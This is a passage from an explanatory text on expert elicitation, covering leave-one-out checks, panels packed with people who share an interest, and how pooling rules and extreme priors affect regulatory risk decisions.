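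A leave-one-out check repeats the calculation without each expert in turn. Without the worried expert in the panel of twelve, the arithmetic mean drops from 1 in 11,900 to 1 in a million. This shows how much the result depends on that expert, but not whether the expert is wrong. The check also fails to detect a panel packed with people who share an interest. Suppose six employees of developers say 1 in a million and six outsiders say 1 in 10,000, giving a geometric mean of 1 in 100,000. Removing any one employee changes the mean only to 1 in 81,000, while removing all six changes it to 1 in 10,000. Analysts should therefore also repeat the calculation without each group that shares an interest.

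These checks are a reason to report several priors instead of one. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* asks analysts to explore how sensitive results are to their choices, and *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* suggests that it may be best to analyse differing judgments separately instead of combining them. If a regulator's limit were 1 in 100 a year, all twelve experts on the panel would put the risk below it, so the pooling rule would not matter. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean would be above it and the geometric mean below, so the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give the twelfth expert and explain why.

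A range of priors can also help someone who wants to delay a decision. In his interview, Cooke cites *Merchants of Doubt* on how private interests spent heavily to create doubt about the harms of smoking and so delay regulation. An interested party could add an extreme prior to make the range so wide that it seems to support no decision. Organisers can require written reasons for each prior and test each one against the record, but when the record covers only a few years, most extreme priors will still pass.
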